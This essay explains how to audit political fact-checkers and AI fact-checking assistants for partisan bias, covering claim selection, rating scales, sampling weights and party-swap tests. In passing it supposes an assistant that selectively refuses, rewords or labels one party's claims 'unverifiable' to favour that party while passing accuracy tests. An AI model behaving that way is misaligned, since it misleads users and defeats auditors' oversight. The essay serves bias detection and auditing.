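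The best evidence on whether PolitiFact singles out a party is *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024). Earlier critics had looked only at politicians who had been fact-checked. Greene and colleagues counted how often PolitiFact checked each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021, including the majority it never checked. A fifth of the members accounted for 90% of the checks, and Senator Bernie Sanders was checked more often than all the members from 22 states combined. After controlling for prominence, social media activity and the quality of what members shared, being a Republican was associated with 0.03 extra checks a year (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.16). Being a party leader or presidential candidate was associated with about two extra checks a year.

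That is good evidence against the charge that PolitiFact checks Republicans in Congress more often. It doesn't cover presidents, and by 2026 PolitiFact had checked Trump about 1,300 times, according to iMEdD Lab. It also covers only how many claims the editors check, not which claims they choose. In the worked example, the parties received 140 and 130 checks, so a study of this design would probably have found nothing wrong.

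### The dispute over the method

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, the political scientists Uscinski and Butler (2013) argued that selection was only one of several flaws in fact-checking. Because fact-checkers don't pick claims systematically, their ratings can make a politician look more or less honest than he or she is. Uscinski and Butler also objected to how fact-checkers divide statements into facts. Someone has to decide whether a sentence with five assertions gets one rating or five. They thought that combining assertions is sometimes necessary to preserve context, but that the decision is subjective because the right context is disputed in politics. They also objected to rating causal claims, which are hard to test, and predictions, which nobody can test yet.

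Nieminen and Sankari describe a case in which the number of false verdicts depends on how a statement is divided. Senator Amy Klobuchar said that millions of Americans needed mental healthcare, that Iowa had only 64 public beds for it, and that the numbers were similar across the country. PolitiFact rated the whole statement "mostly true". The first assertion was true and the second roughly true, but the third was false, because Iowa had two beds per 100,000 people and the country as a whole had 11.7. Rating the three assertions separately would therefore add a false verdict that the single rating doesn't show. A checker who split up one party's statements and rated the other's whole could change the totals without misjudging any fact.

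The same ambiguity affects people who count others' ratings. In 2018 Kalev Leetaru, who ran a project that sorted fact-checks into separate claims, criticized the Post for giving its worst rating to two statements by Trump that were literally true. As Poynter (2018) reports, the Post replied that the rating covered five statements together. Leetaru answered that a casual reader would apply it to each one.

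Fact-checkers also rate some predictions, although RJI, a journalism institute whose student fellow interviewed editors at all three outlets, lists predictions among the things they avoid. PolitiFact gave a "mostly true" rating to Mitt Romney's statement that Pakistan would soon have more nuclear warheads than Britain. Experts thought this plausible, but Nieminen and Sankari point out that a forecast can be plausible without yet being true.

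In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler had made a selection error of their own by drawing examples from outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently. She added that they had not measured how common the bad practices were. She offered her findings of high agreement among fact-checkers, discussed earlier, as evidence that the method works, and argued that its purpose is to inform people about particular claims, not to identify who lies most.

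In his rejoinder, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) argued that shared political bias would explain the agreement equally well. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes or the future. Graves (2017), in *Anatomy of a fact check*, drew on observation of working fact-checkers to defend their judgments. He argued that they rarely check a claim against one plain fact and instead rely on whether the evidence from different sources fits together. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of naivety, but it does not address how fact-checkers select claims. Adiprasetio, Rahmawan and colleagues examined Uscinski and Butler's questions at seven Indonesian fact-checking organizations and found that the choice of claims there was arbitrary too.

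Amazeen and Uscinski and Butler disagree less about selection than they seem to. If fact-checking is meant to inform people about particular claims, as Amazeen says, then choosing claims haphazardly does little harm to any single verdict. It does rule out scorecards, as Uscinski and Butler set out to show. Their point about causal claims is harder to answer. Judging whether a tariff reduced employment requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, so an auditor who uses one economist's estimate as the reference verdict may be testing the tool against a rival premise.

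### What changes when the checker is an assistant

With a customized assistant, users choose most of the claims. If most users are conservatives who paste in Democrats' statements they doubt, the log will contain many false Democratic claims even if the tool is fair. A tool popular with liberals will show the opposite pattern. On X, as noted earlier, members of both parties asked more often about Republican posts. If an operator publishes "false rates by party" from such a log, the rates will depend on which claims users doubted as well as on how accurate the politicians were.

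The vendor chooses the demonstrations and the benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. An assistant with any slant could produce ten impressive examples for a website, since the vendor could have discarded ninety others. A high benchmark score can be almost as uninformative. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 claims, mostly about science, geography and celebrities, and 50 of them are political. A partisan premise that makes one in five of the political verdicts wrong lowers the overall score by only one percentage point.

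The assistant may also decline to rate a claim, for example by calling it an opinion. Suppose it receives 100 false claims from each party, declines 40 of party A's, and correctly rates all the rest false. An accuracy test that skips refusals would give it a perfect score, but its users would see 60 claims from party A rated false and 100 from party B.

Rewording a claim before judging it is harder to notice. If the claim is "Republicans voted to gut Medicaid", about a bill that slows the growth of the program's spending, the assistant could judge "Republicans voted to reduce planned Medicaid spending", which is true, or "Republicans voted to end Medicaid", which is false. It could make the same choice with "Democrats voted for open borders", about a bill that loosens the asylum rules. If it rewords one claim generously and the other literally, it can be correct about both sentences it judged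 and still favor a party.

An assistant is much easier to audit than a newsroom in one respect, because the auditor can choose which claims it checks. Anyone can submit 600 claims to a public assistant, whereas a critic can't make PolitiFact check 600 statements of their choosing. The auditor loses this control if the claims come from a source that has already selected them.

### How a PolitiFact test set affects an audit

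Many ready-made test sets come from such a source. LIAR, released in 2017 and widely used since, consists of about 12,800 short statements with PolitiFact's ratings. Greene and colleagues cite it among the data sets that researchers build from fact-checks, and warn that any bias in selection could pass into automated systems. They also warn that a tool built on PolitiFact's data may do badly on the kinds of claims that less prominent politicians make. An audit that uses the same data would miss this weakness.

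The worked example shows another problem if we treat its 270 checked claims as a test set for three crude rules that use no evidence.

| Rule | Correct in the test set | Correct among all 2,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Call party A's claims false and party B's true | 180 of 270 (67%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Call everything false | 150 of 270 (56%) | 400 (20%) |
| Call everything true | 120 of 270 (44%) | 1,600 (80%) |

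The purely partisan rule scores highest on the test set, even though the parties are equally honest. A tool that relied on the speaker's party when the evidence was weak would be more accurate because of its bias, and an auditor who looked only at the score would prefer it to a fair tool. The LIAR dataset makes it easier for a tool to rely on party, because each statement comes with the speaker's party and a tally of the speaker's past ratings.

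A fair tool can also look slanted on such a set. Suppose it gets 10% of claims wrong, regardless of party or whether they are true. It rates 10 false claims from party A as true and 4 true ones as false. For party B, it rates 5 false claims as true and 8 true ones as false. Then 18 errors help party A and only 9 help party B, because the test set contains more false claims from party A and more true claims from party B. Counting the direction of a tool's departures from a human checker, as suggested earlier, therefore requires the same mix of true and false claims from both parties. If the mix differs, the auditor should compare the parties' error rates separately for true and false claims, which in this example are all 10%.

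### A sampling plan

An auditor should first define the population, meaning all the claims the audit will draw conclusions about. It might be every checkable claim in the television ads and floor speeches of both parties' candidates for Congress during one autumn. FactCheck.org's rule of using the same venues for both parties is worth copying, but the auditor should not adopt its preference for doubtful statements. Starting from published fact-checks would leave out most politicians. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* found that 50 state and local projects checked only about 1,300 claims in the 2022 campaign up to Election Day.

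The next step is to write a rule for splitting compound statements, before anyone sees the tool's verdicts. A workable rule is one assertion per item, except where the speaker's point is the comparison between two assertions. "Politicians earn X while teachers earn Y" can mislead even if both figures are right, so the comparison needs its own item. People can apply such a rule fairly consistently. When Nieminen and Sankari independently coded the same PolitiFact checks, their agreement on which ones contained compound claims reached an alpha of 0.92. Their agreement on whether a claim was checkable was lower, at about 0.70, so two people should make that decision separately and list the claims they exclude. The list should include predictions, but disputed causal claims can stay in the audit as a separate group.

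Someone who cannot see the speaker's name then sorts the list into probably true and probably false claims. At a minute each, 2,000 claims take about 33 hours. Mistakes are acceptable in this quick sort because it only serves to ensure that the sample includes enough of both kinds. The proper reference verdicts come later, and only for the sampled claims.

The auditor now draws 30 claims at random from each combination of party, topic and expected truth. Two parties, five topics and two levels of expected truth make 20 combinations, so the sample has 600 claims. It needs true claims as well as false ones. On false claims alone, a tool that calls everything false would score 100%, and the audit could not detect a tool that wrongly rates one party's true claims as false. The sample includes roughly 150 true claims from each party. If the tool wrongly rates about a tenth of them as false, a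 difference between the parties of less than about 7 percentage points could easily be chance.

Each claim should go to the tool in its original words. The auditor records the verdict, any refusal, and, if the answer restates the claim, the wording the tool judged. A reviewer who doesn't know the speaker's party can then mark whether the restatement made the claim easier or harder to defend. The auditor should list refusals for each party in a separate column next to the error rates, so that refusing to answer cannot improve a tool's record.

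Because the sample contains far more false claims than the population does, its raw totals mean little. To estimate how often the tool would call a party's claims false across the whole population, the auditor weights each cell by its real size:

estimated false rate = Σ (N_h / N) × r_h

Here N is the number of claims the party made, N_h is the number of those in cell h, and r_h is the share of sampled claims in that cell that the tool called false. We can return to the two equally honest parties, ignoring topics and assuming that the quick sort was right. If the sample is half true and half false, a tool that errs on 10% of all claims would call half the sampled claims false. Weighting each cell by its share of the party's claims gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% for each party, against a real rate of 20%. If the tool instead called 15% of party A's true claims false, party A's figure would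 rise to 30%. Those four points represent 40 true claims by party A that the tool would have called false but would have accepted from party B.

The weighting works because the auditor knows what share of each cell went into the sample. The same method would correct the misleading rates of 71% and 38%. Dividing party A's 100 false claims by 0.5 and its 40 true ones by 0.05 gives the original 200 and 800. A newsroom that chooses claims by news judgment can't do this, because it has no record of how many true claims it passed over.

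## Rating scales: how the choice of labels creates or hides a slant

To measure how often a tool calls a party's claims false, an auditor has to decide which of the tool's labels count as false. That is easy with two labels, but PolitiFact uses six, and the result can depend on whether "mostly false" counts as false. A tool can also get every fact right and still favor a party through the labels it assigns.

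### What the common scales measure

*Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) defines the site's six labels. A true statement is accurate with nothing significant missing, and a mostly true one is accurate but needs clarification. A half-true statement is partly accurate but omits important details or context. A mostly false one contains some truth but omits "critical facts" that would change the impression it gives. A false statement is inaccurate, and a Pants on Fire statement is inaccurate and ridiculous. Much of the scale therefore measures missing context, and the last step measures ridiculousness. The line between half true and mostly false depends on whether the missing facts are "important" or "critical", and careful people could easily disagree about that.

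The labels have also changed over time. An earlier version by Adair required a half-true statement to be accurate, not just partly accurate. In July 2011 the site renamed "barely true" as "mostly false", on old articles as well as new ones, but kept the definition. Adair (2011), in *A change in the meter*, reports that the label made up 13% of the national site's ratings. Renaming it would have immediately raised the share of ratings with "false" in their name by 13 percentage points, although no editor had changed their mind about a claim.

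PolitiFact still uses the label Pants on Fire. Jacobson (2026), in *No, economic growth data was not purposefully faked*, applied it to President Trump's claim that growth figures published before the election contained a "purposeful" error. Five months earlier, the site applied it to a claim by Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, that a Republican rival took $14 million as a pharmaceutical lobbyist. Graham (2026), in *Alert The Media! PolitiFact Located a Lying Dem*, counted more than 50 such labels for Republicans and conservatives in the nearly two years since a Democrat had last received one. This count has the selection problem described earlier. It also depends on judgments about whether false claims are ridiculous, which no document can settle. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) merges the label into "false" because it assesses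 only truthfulness.

Language models have trouble reproducing PolitiFact's distinction between False and Pants on Fire. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the test of 15 models mentioned earlier. The best performer could search the web and also received summaries of PolitiFact articles with the verdicts attached. It correctly labeled 98% of the False claims but only 64% of the Pants on Fire ones, and it seems to have labeled most of the rest False. The difficulty of judging whether a claim is ridiculous may not be the only reason, since the system also failed to find the right summary more often for Pants on Fire claims.

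The Washington Post's Pinocchio ratings combine accuracy with consistency and repetition. According to Glenn Kessler's website, one Pinocchio means some omissions and exaggerations but no outright falsehood. Two mean significant omissions or exaggerations, perhaps with a factual error. Three mean a significant factual error or an obvious contradiction, and four are for "whoppers". An upside-down Pinocchio marks an unacknowledged change of position, which concerns consistency rather than truth. In 2018 the Post added a "Bottomless Pinocchio" for claims that had earned three or four Pinocchios and that the speaker had repeated at least 20 times, although repetition makes a claim more harmful, not more false. Political Wire's *Bottomless Pinocchios* (2018) reports that 14 of Trump's statements qualified immediately and that no other elected official's did.

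Other scales have labels that don't fit on a line from true to false. Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings* explains that the site uses many labels because a one-word verdict on a complicated topic can mislead. Different labels don't always mean that fact-checkers disagree. Lee and colleagues found only one conflicting verdict between Snopes and PolitiFact after adjusting for minor rating differences.

Even a simple scale of true, false and unverifiable needs a rule for claims with no evidence either way. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks the encyclopedic knowledge of language models, instructs its checker to mark a claim "refuted" only if the evidence contradicts it. Without this rule, a model tends to treat missing evidence as refutation, which inflates the number of "false" verdicts. PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker. If a politician claims that a mayor's brother got a city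 contract, and no records confirm or contradict it, the verdict would be "insufficient" under LLMpedia's rule but could be "false" under PolitiFact's.

A score from 0 to 100 avoids labels but still needs a definition. The company NewsGuard rates the reliability of news websites on this scale. If a tool gives a claim a falsity score of 70, that might mean that the claim has a 70% probability of being false, that it is far from the truth, or that the error is serious. If a senator gets a date wrong by one day, a tool might put the probability that the claim is false at 99%, even though the error is small.

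### How well two outlets' labels match

Markowitz and colleagues tested how well PolitiFact's scale matches the Post's, using statements President Trump made during his first term. They started with 513 statements PolitiFact had rated half true or worse. Two researchers separately searched the Post's database for each statement, accepting a match if the topic and some of the wording were the same and the dates were within three days. They found matches for 397 statements (77.4%).

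The share was about 80% for each of the three worst labels but 65% for half-true statements. The database left out anything that received only one Pinocchio, so the Post may have checked some of the missing half-truths too. Part of the apparent difference in selection could therefore be a difference in severity.

The researchers could compare PolitiFact's and the Post's severity ratings for 109 statements. The correlation was 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the ratings rise exactly in step. Merging PolitiFact's Pants on Fire and false labels barely changed it. The outlets agreed almost perfectly on Pants on Fire statements, but the half-true ones were scattered, seemingly at random, across the Post's Pinocchio scale. Most differences were a single step, and only six were two steps. Trump's statement that he had won awards on environmental protection, for example, got four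 Pinocchios from the Post but a half true from PolitiFact, which credited him for a personal award he received for donating land.

The correlation probably understates how well the outlets agree in general, because this sample had no true statements and leaving out one end of a scale usually weakens a correlation. The scales also don't match one to one. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, told Poynter that two Pinocchios could equal either half true or mostly false.

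Markowitz and colleagues found nearly complete agreement on whether a statement was false. Their main comparison was almost certain to show this, because the Post's database contained only false and misleading statements. Their other checks are more informative. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, only one appeared in the Post's database. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, Snopes had covered 8 and FactCheck.org 21, and neither contradicted PolitiFact on whether a statement was true. The four researchers also investigated ten of the statements themselves, without looking at published fact-checks. They were unanimous on eight. On the other two, one of them thought the evidence was too ambiguous to call the statement false.

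To see whether the results depended on the president's party, they repeated the search for President Biden's first 100 days. PolitiFact had rated only 11 of his statements half true or worse, and 6 of these (55%) were on the Post's list. With so few statements, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%, so it could match the 77% for Trump or differ greatly from it. Only one researcher did the matching. The comparison covered only which statements the outlets checked, so it can't show whether either outlet rated one party more harshly.

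### A slant in the cutpoints alone

Checkers agree on what is false but differ by one step on how false it is. We would expect this pattern if they see much the same errors but divide the scale differently. Suppose that every claim has a hidden degree of falsity from 0 to 100, and that each checker estimates it and then picks a label using the checker's own cutpoints. If one checker's "mostly false" begins at 50 and another's at 60, they will label a claim at 55 differently even though they agree on everything that is wrong with it.

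A strict checker isn't slanted if it uses the same cutpoints for everyone, but a checker can be slanted by using different cutpoints for each party. Suppose both parties' claims are spread evenly from 40 to 70 in falsity. For both parties, the tool's "half true" rating begins at 30 and its "false" rating begins above 70, but "mostly false" begins at 50 for party A and at 60 for party B.

| What the auditor counts | Party A | Party B |
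|---|---|---|
| Half true or worse | 100% | 100% |
| Mostly false or worse | 20/30 = 67% | 10/30 = 33% |
| False only | 0% | 0% |

Party A gets twice as many bad ratings for equally false claims, but an auditor who counts only "false" ratings would find no difference. The premise affects only the last step, choosing a label for the error. Merging labels can also exaggerate differences. When Lim split two scales in half, neighboring ratings became opposites.

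*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) gives a real example of how much strictness matters. It used two automatic checkers to test whether evidence supported 2,000 claims made by Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search tool. MiniCheck marked 28.8% as unsupported, and a language model acting as judge marked 11.0%. If the two had differed only in strictness, MiniCheck would have marked every claim that the more lenient judge did. It marked about four-fifths of them (8.7% of all claims), so strictness seems to explain much of the gap but not all of it. Both checkers marked finance claims as unsupported most often. A difference between topics, or between parties, is more convincing if it appears under both a strict standard and a lenient one.

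Human editors also shift the boundaries between ratings. In February 2012 PolitiFact rated as mostly true a statement by Senator Marco Rubio, a Republican, that a majority of Americans are conservative. After readers objected, the site changed the rating to half true. Mediaite's *PolitiFact Re-Evaluates Marco Rubio Ruling, Changes ‘Mostly True’ To ‘Half True’* reports that the debate was over whether to judge his literal words or his underlying point. A claim by Hillary Clinton, a Democrat, about classified emails went from half true to false in three days, according to iMediaEthics' *Why PolitiFact Changed its Hillary Clinton Classified E-mails Fact Check*.

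PolitiFact has some protection against such shifts. Three editors decide each rating, usually by consensus, according to iMEdD Lab. They also ask how the site handled similar claims before, the American Press Institute reports. An assistant that starts every conversation afresh can't compare a Democrat's exaggeration with one by a Republican that it rated yesterday, unless the operator gives it a record of past verdicts.

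### "Unverifiable", "missing context" and no answer

A tool can also favor one party by labeling its poorly documented false claims "unverifiable" while labeling the same kind of claim from the other party "false." Most accuracy tests would miss this because the tool would never call a false claim true. How much this helps the favored party depends on how readers understand "unverifiable."

*The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2021) tested how verdict labels affect belief in 11,145 Americans aged 18 to 36. Each participant rated one of ten rumors that Snopes had listed as unproven, on a scale from −2 (definitely false) to 2 (definitely true). They then saw a randomly chosen verdict, or none, and rated the rumor again. Those who saw "Lack of Evidence" ended up 0.21 points more skeptical than those who saw no verdict, and about as skeptical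 as those who saw "Mostly False". "Mixed Evidence" and "Divided Evidence" had no such effect. The shift was 0.18 points for liberals, which could be chance, 0.25 for people in the middle and 0.28 for conservatives. "Unverifiable" is therefore not a neutral label, at least for young adults reading about rumors, and a tool that applies it to one party's true claims can make readers doubt them without calling them false.

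Withholding a verdict may make a claim more believable. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* describes an earlier finding by Pennycook and colleagues that when some headlines carry a "false" label, people find the unlabeled ones more believable. If an assistant rates one party's false claims but declines to rate the other's, the second party may gain credibility. An auditor should therefore count refusals and "unverifiable" verdicts separately.

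Uneven use of labels like "not enough information" doesn't prove a slant, because models use such labels badly even without a partisan premise. DeVerna and colleagues let their models answer "not enough information". The models typically did so for less than 10% of claims, and often failed to when they should have, but the rate nearly doubled for claims PolitiFact had rated Pants on Fire. Even a fair tool would therefore give this answer more often for a party whose politicians make more outlandish claims. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) used GPT-3.5 to remove unverifiable claims from its data, then had GPT-4 review everything GPT-3.5 had rejected, because GPT-3.5 had marked so many verifiable claims as unverifiable. Models also have trouble with labels for mixed evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) found that they chose "refutes" too often on a test set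 with a "conflicting evidence" label.

"Missing context" is harder to place because it can apply to a statement that is literally true. PolitiFact lowers the rating for it, while other checkers use a separate label. To test for uneven use, the auditor can collect literally true claims from both parties and have someone who doesn't know who made each claim mark the ones that omit something important. The auditor can then check how often the tool adds the label in each group.

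### Do readers need a rating?

A tool could avoid the problems with labels by giving only a written explanation. Brooks Jackson, who co-founded FactCheck.org, criticized "inflexible rating systems" as too subjective. In the Duke Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), Adair agrees that reducing a complex check to "half true" is subjective but defends it as a service to people who won't read 1,000 words. Poynter adds that choosing a rating forces the reporter to reach a conclusion.

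*Correcting political and consumer misperceptions* (Amazeen, Thorson and colleagues, 2017) compared written corrections with and without a visual truth scale in an online experiment. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, the scale made corrections more effective for nonpolitical claims but made no difference for political ones. Readers generally preferred the versions with a scale. The wording of the explanation may also matter little. *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021) tested corrections on 2,228 people who had said they would share a false story, and found little difference between direct and hedged corrections or between short and detailed ones.

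These results suggest that a slanted label may mislead readers of the full explanation less than critics fear. They don't cover people who see the label without the explanation, for instance in a screenshot or a tally of each party's ratings. Removing the label wouldn't remove the slant, since the assistant can still call the same error "a slight overstatement" or "a serious distortion" in its explanation, and such wording is harder for an auditor to count than labels.

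### Auditing the scale

The operator should publish a definition of each label, with examples on both sides of every cutpoint, and date each change. The definitions should cover who bears the burden of proof and when the tool may answer "unverifiable". This is a modest request, since DeVerna and colleagues printed the definitions they gave their models, and LLMpedia's instructions include three worked examples of the rule about missing evidence. If the operator refuses, the auditor can still estimate the cutpoints from the verdicts.

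The auditor should then compare the parties on the original scale and on every merged version of it, as in the table above. A single merged score can hide a slant and make a tool look more accurate than it is. DeVerna and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3 matched nearly 70% of PolitiFact's verdicts when the researchers merged the labels into true and false. On the full scale, it matched between 10% and 47%, depending on the label.

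To find out whether the cutpoints themselves differ, the auditor can use ordinal regression, a statistical method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between them. It estimates how the chance of a harsher label rises as claims become more false. For each label k and party p, the model is:

log-odds(label k or worse) = a × (x − t_kp)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The claim's degree of falsity is x, a measures how consistently the tool's labels follow x, and the cutpoint t_kp is the falsity at which the tool has a 50% chance of giving party p's claim label k or worse. Suppose a is 0.2 and the cutpoint for "mostly false" is 50 for party A and 60 for party B. For a claim with a falsity of 55, the log-odds are 0.2 × (55 − 50) = 1 for party A and 0.2 × (55 − 60) = −1 for party B, so the chance of "mostly false" or worse is 73% for party A and 27% for party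 B.

The auditor fits the model twice, once with the same cutpoints for both parties and once with separate ones, and checks whether the second fits better than chance would explain. Each label needs its own cutpoint for each party, because a single shift for the whole scale would dilute a slant that affects only the middle. If the claims are spread evenly from 40 to 70 and the tool is as consistent as in this example, the auditor can estimate the gap between the parties' cutpoints to within about 4 points using 100 claims from each party. "Unverifiable" and refusals don't fit in this order, so they need a separate yes-or-no regression that accounts for how much evidence exists as well as how false the claim is.

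The method only works if x comes from outside the tool. An auditor who had only the labels couldn't tell a harsher cutpoint for party A from more false claims by party A. For claims about numbers, x can be the size of the error, such as the percentage by which a senator overstated a budget. For other claims, it can be the average score from several human checkers who don't know who made the claim.

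Errors in those human scores can make a fair tool look slanted. If party A's claims are worse on average than party B's, then among claims scored 55, party A's will tend to be slightly worse than 55 and party B's slightly better. A fair tool would then rate party A's claims more harshly, and the regression would show a slant. Using more checkers per claim reduces this problem, and using claims whose numerical errors the auditor can measure exactly avoids it.

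The auditor should also ask the tool for a falsity score beside each label, and define what the score means. A label changes only when a claim crosses the cutoff between two labels, whereas a score can show smaller shifts. In an experiment on fine-tuned models, described later, numerical ratings showed effects that one-word verdicts did not. Because asking for a score might change the label, the auditor should run each claim both with and without the request.

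The score also helps to locate a slant. Suppose two claims, one from each party, contain errors of the same size. If the tool gives both a 55 but calls one mostly false and the other half true, the slant is in the cutpoints, and the operator could fix it with a clearer rule. If it gives one a 62 and the other a 48, the slant entered earlier, for example through the sources or the interpretation of the claim, and new labels would not remove it.

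## Swap tests: changing the speaker or the party and watching the verdict

The earlier example of a Republican's $900 billion spending claim didn't show whether the tool was strict with everybody or only with Republicans. An outsider can find out by attributing the same sentence to a Democrat and submitting it again. This swap test changes one politically revealing detail of a claim and checks whether the verdict changes. The tool judges the same error both times, so the auditor doesn't need a reference verdict. This means the test also works on half-truths and disputed wording, where human checkers disagree too much to provide a reference verdict.

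A fact-checking model's input often identifies the speaker. DeVerna and colleagues gave their models a "STATEMENT ORIGINATOR" with every claim. Users of a customized assistant supply the same information whenever they paste in a post with its author's name.

### Running the test

The auditor writes each claim in two versions, such as "A Republican senator said the bill will cost $900 billion" and "A Democratic senator said the bill will cost $900 billion". An unnamed senator works better than a named one, because an assistant that searches the web might find that someone else made the claim and rate the attribution instead of the figure.

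The auditor gives the tool each version in a new conversation, because the tool might make its answers match if both versions were in the same one. The auditor runs each version several times, in shuffled order so that an update to the tool halfway through affects both parties equally. The auditor then compares the two verdicts on each claim, rather than the verdicts on two lists of different claims. Other details can be swapped in the same way, such as the trust label on a source.

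A party swap only shows whether the tool treats speakers differently. A tool passes if it rates "the higher minimum wage cost jobs" false for every speaker, even if that rating depends on a left-wing premise about which economists to trust. To find a premise about content, the auditor needs mirrored claims, which make the same statement about each side, such as "violent crime rose in cities with Democratic mayors" and "violent crime rose in cities with Republican mayors."

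### When the verdict should change

First-person claims don't belong in a swap test, because changing the speaker changes the claim, and a different verdict can be correct. In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) swapped the gender of speakers and printed some of the verdicts that changed. GPT-4.1 Mini rated the statement "Everything I have said (on the campaign trail) has been factually accurate" false from a "Former President" and true from a "Former Female President". The statement is about the speaker's own record, and the United States has never had a female president, so the model was not judging the same claim twice.

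A speaker's record can also be evidence. If 40% of one senator's statements are false and 20% of another's, a tool with nothing else to go on has a reason to doubt the first senator more. But suppose the tool finds a government table that agrees with the claim, and such agreement is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Dividing the odds of falsity by 99 leaves a 0.7% chance that the claim is false if the first senator made it, and a 0.3% chance if the second did. The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to less than half a point, so the speaker's record can't justify a verdict that still depends heavily on the speaker when there is a table like this.

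A party label is much weaker evidence than a personal record, since the published tallies for each party reflect which claims the checkers selected. The auditor can avoid most of the argument over whether a label should count as evidence by using claims that official records settle, or claims on topics not associated with either party, such as the length of a bridge. For this reason, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, a study of whether models doubt posters with low-status jobs, attached party labels only to politically neutral claims. But a partisan premise may never affect the verdict on a claim about a bridge. The $900 billion claim is a useful compromise, because the estimate is public but people can disagree about how severely to rate the error.

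Mirrored claims are harder to make fair because they are rarely equally true. Violent crime, for example, may have risen in one group of cities and fallen in the other. The auditor can use official statistics to build pairs with equal errors. If employment grew by 2.0% under a Democratic governor and by 3.0% under a Republican one, the auditor can write that it grew by 2.4% and 3.6%, which overstates both figures by a fifth. Other pairs should understate the growth by a fifth, because a tool might be lenient about exaggerated praise and strict about exaggerated criticism.

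The wording of the two claims also has to match. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) replaced words in German claims with softer or harsher ones that kept the facts the same but changed the political connotation. Judgmental words affected the six tested models' true-or-false verdicts more than political leaning did. A few models showed signs of political bias, and telling them to be objective did not reduce it. So if an auditor compares "Republicans gutted the program" with "Democrats trimmed the program", a difference in the verdicts may come from "gutted" rather than from the party.

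### Counting the changed verdicts

Suppose the auditor runs 400 claims under both labels and gets these results:

| | False under the Democratic label | Not false under the Democratic label |
|---|---|---|
| **False under the Republican label** | 160 | 34 |
| **Not false under the Republican label** | 14 | 192 |

The tool rated 194 claims false under the Republican label (48.5%) and 174 under the Democratic one (43.5%), a net shift of 5 percentage points. The 352 claims whose verdict stayed the same say nothing about which label the tool favors. If it favored neither, the 48 changed verdicts should split about evenly, like 48 tosses of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split. With b for the 34 claims and c for the 14:

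χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (34 − 14)² / 48 ≈ 8.3

A tool that favored neither label would produce a split at least this uneven about four times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.004). The 95% confidence interval for the net shift runs from about 1.6 to 8.4 points, so the test gives good evidence of a shift but only a rough estimate of its size.

A critic might report the same result as "the party label changed 12% of verdicts", which sounds worse. To see how much of that is noise, the auditor repeats the test with a detail that cannot matter, such as the senator's star sign. Suppose 21 claims are rated false only when the senator is a Leo, and 19 only when the senator is a Virgo. Changing the star sign has then changed 10% of verdicts, nearly as many as changing the party did. But the star-sign changes nearly cancel out, with a net shift of only half a point, while the party changes go more in one direction.

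The auditor should establish the noise floor with several irrelevant details, such as the senator's favorite color or pet, because any single one might happen to have little effect. If a tenth of verdicts change across 400 claims, the net shift for each detail would usually fall within about 3 points of zero by chance alone. If the shifts are more spread out than that, the tool reacts consistently to details that should not matter, and its reaction to a party label may be just as meaningless.

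Suppose the extra spread has a standard deviation of 2 points. Adding it to the uncertainty of the party result widens the interval to between −0.2 and 10.2 points. The interval now includes zero, so a result that passed McNemar's test can no longer be distinguished from noise. AlDahoul and Zaki make this kind of correction when they measure how training changes a model's reaction to a poster's job.

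### Positive controls and repeated runs

When a swap doesn't change the verdict, the tool may be fair, or it may have ignored the line naming the speaker. To help distinguish these cases, the auditor can run a positive control by adding something that ought to affect the verdict, such as a note that fact-checkers rated two of the speaker's earlier posts false. If the verdict still doesn't change, the swap test provides little evidence that the tool is fair.

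The control can work on one kind of answer and fail on another. In tests of seven commercial models, AlDahoul and Zaki found that such a note raised every model's numerical estimate of how likely a claim was to be false, but barely changed the one-word verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. An auditor who had collected only those verdicts could have concluded little from seeing no shift after a swap.

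Repeated runs reduce the noise. If a tool gives its usual verdict on a claim 90% of the time, two single runs will disagree 18% of the time even when the claim is unchanged. If the auditor runs each version five times and takes the majority verdict, chance disagreements fall to about 1.7%. The five runs still count as one claim, because a tool that makes an error on a claim may make the same error every time. Treating 400 claims with five runs each as 2,000 claims would make the result look far more certain than it is.

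### How many claims and how many comparisons

To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs roughly this many claims:

n ≈ 7.85 × (share of verdicts that change) / (net shift)²

If 12% of verdicts change, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 375 claims, so the worked example is just large enough. Detecting a 2-point shift takes 7.85 × 0.12 / 0.02² ≈ 2,355 claims. The sample of 600 claims described earlier for measuring error rates could detect a shift of about 4 points.

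Repeating runs reduces the number of claims an auditor needs. If using the majority verdict from five runs cut the share of verdicts that change with the label to 5%, about 980 claims would be enough to detect a 2-point shift. But running each claim five times under both labels would take 9,800 checks, compared with 4,710 for running the larger list once under each label. Repeating runs therefore makes sense only when suitable claims are hard to find.

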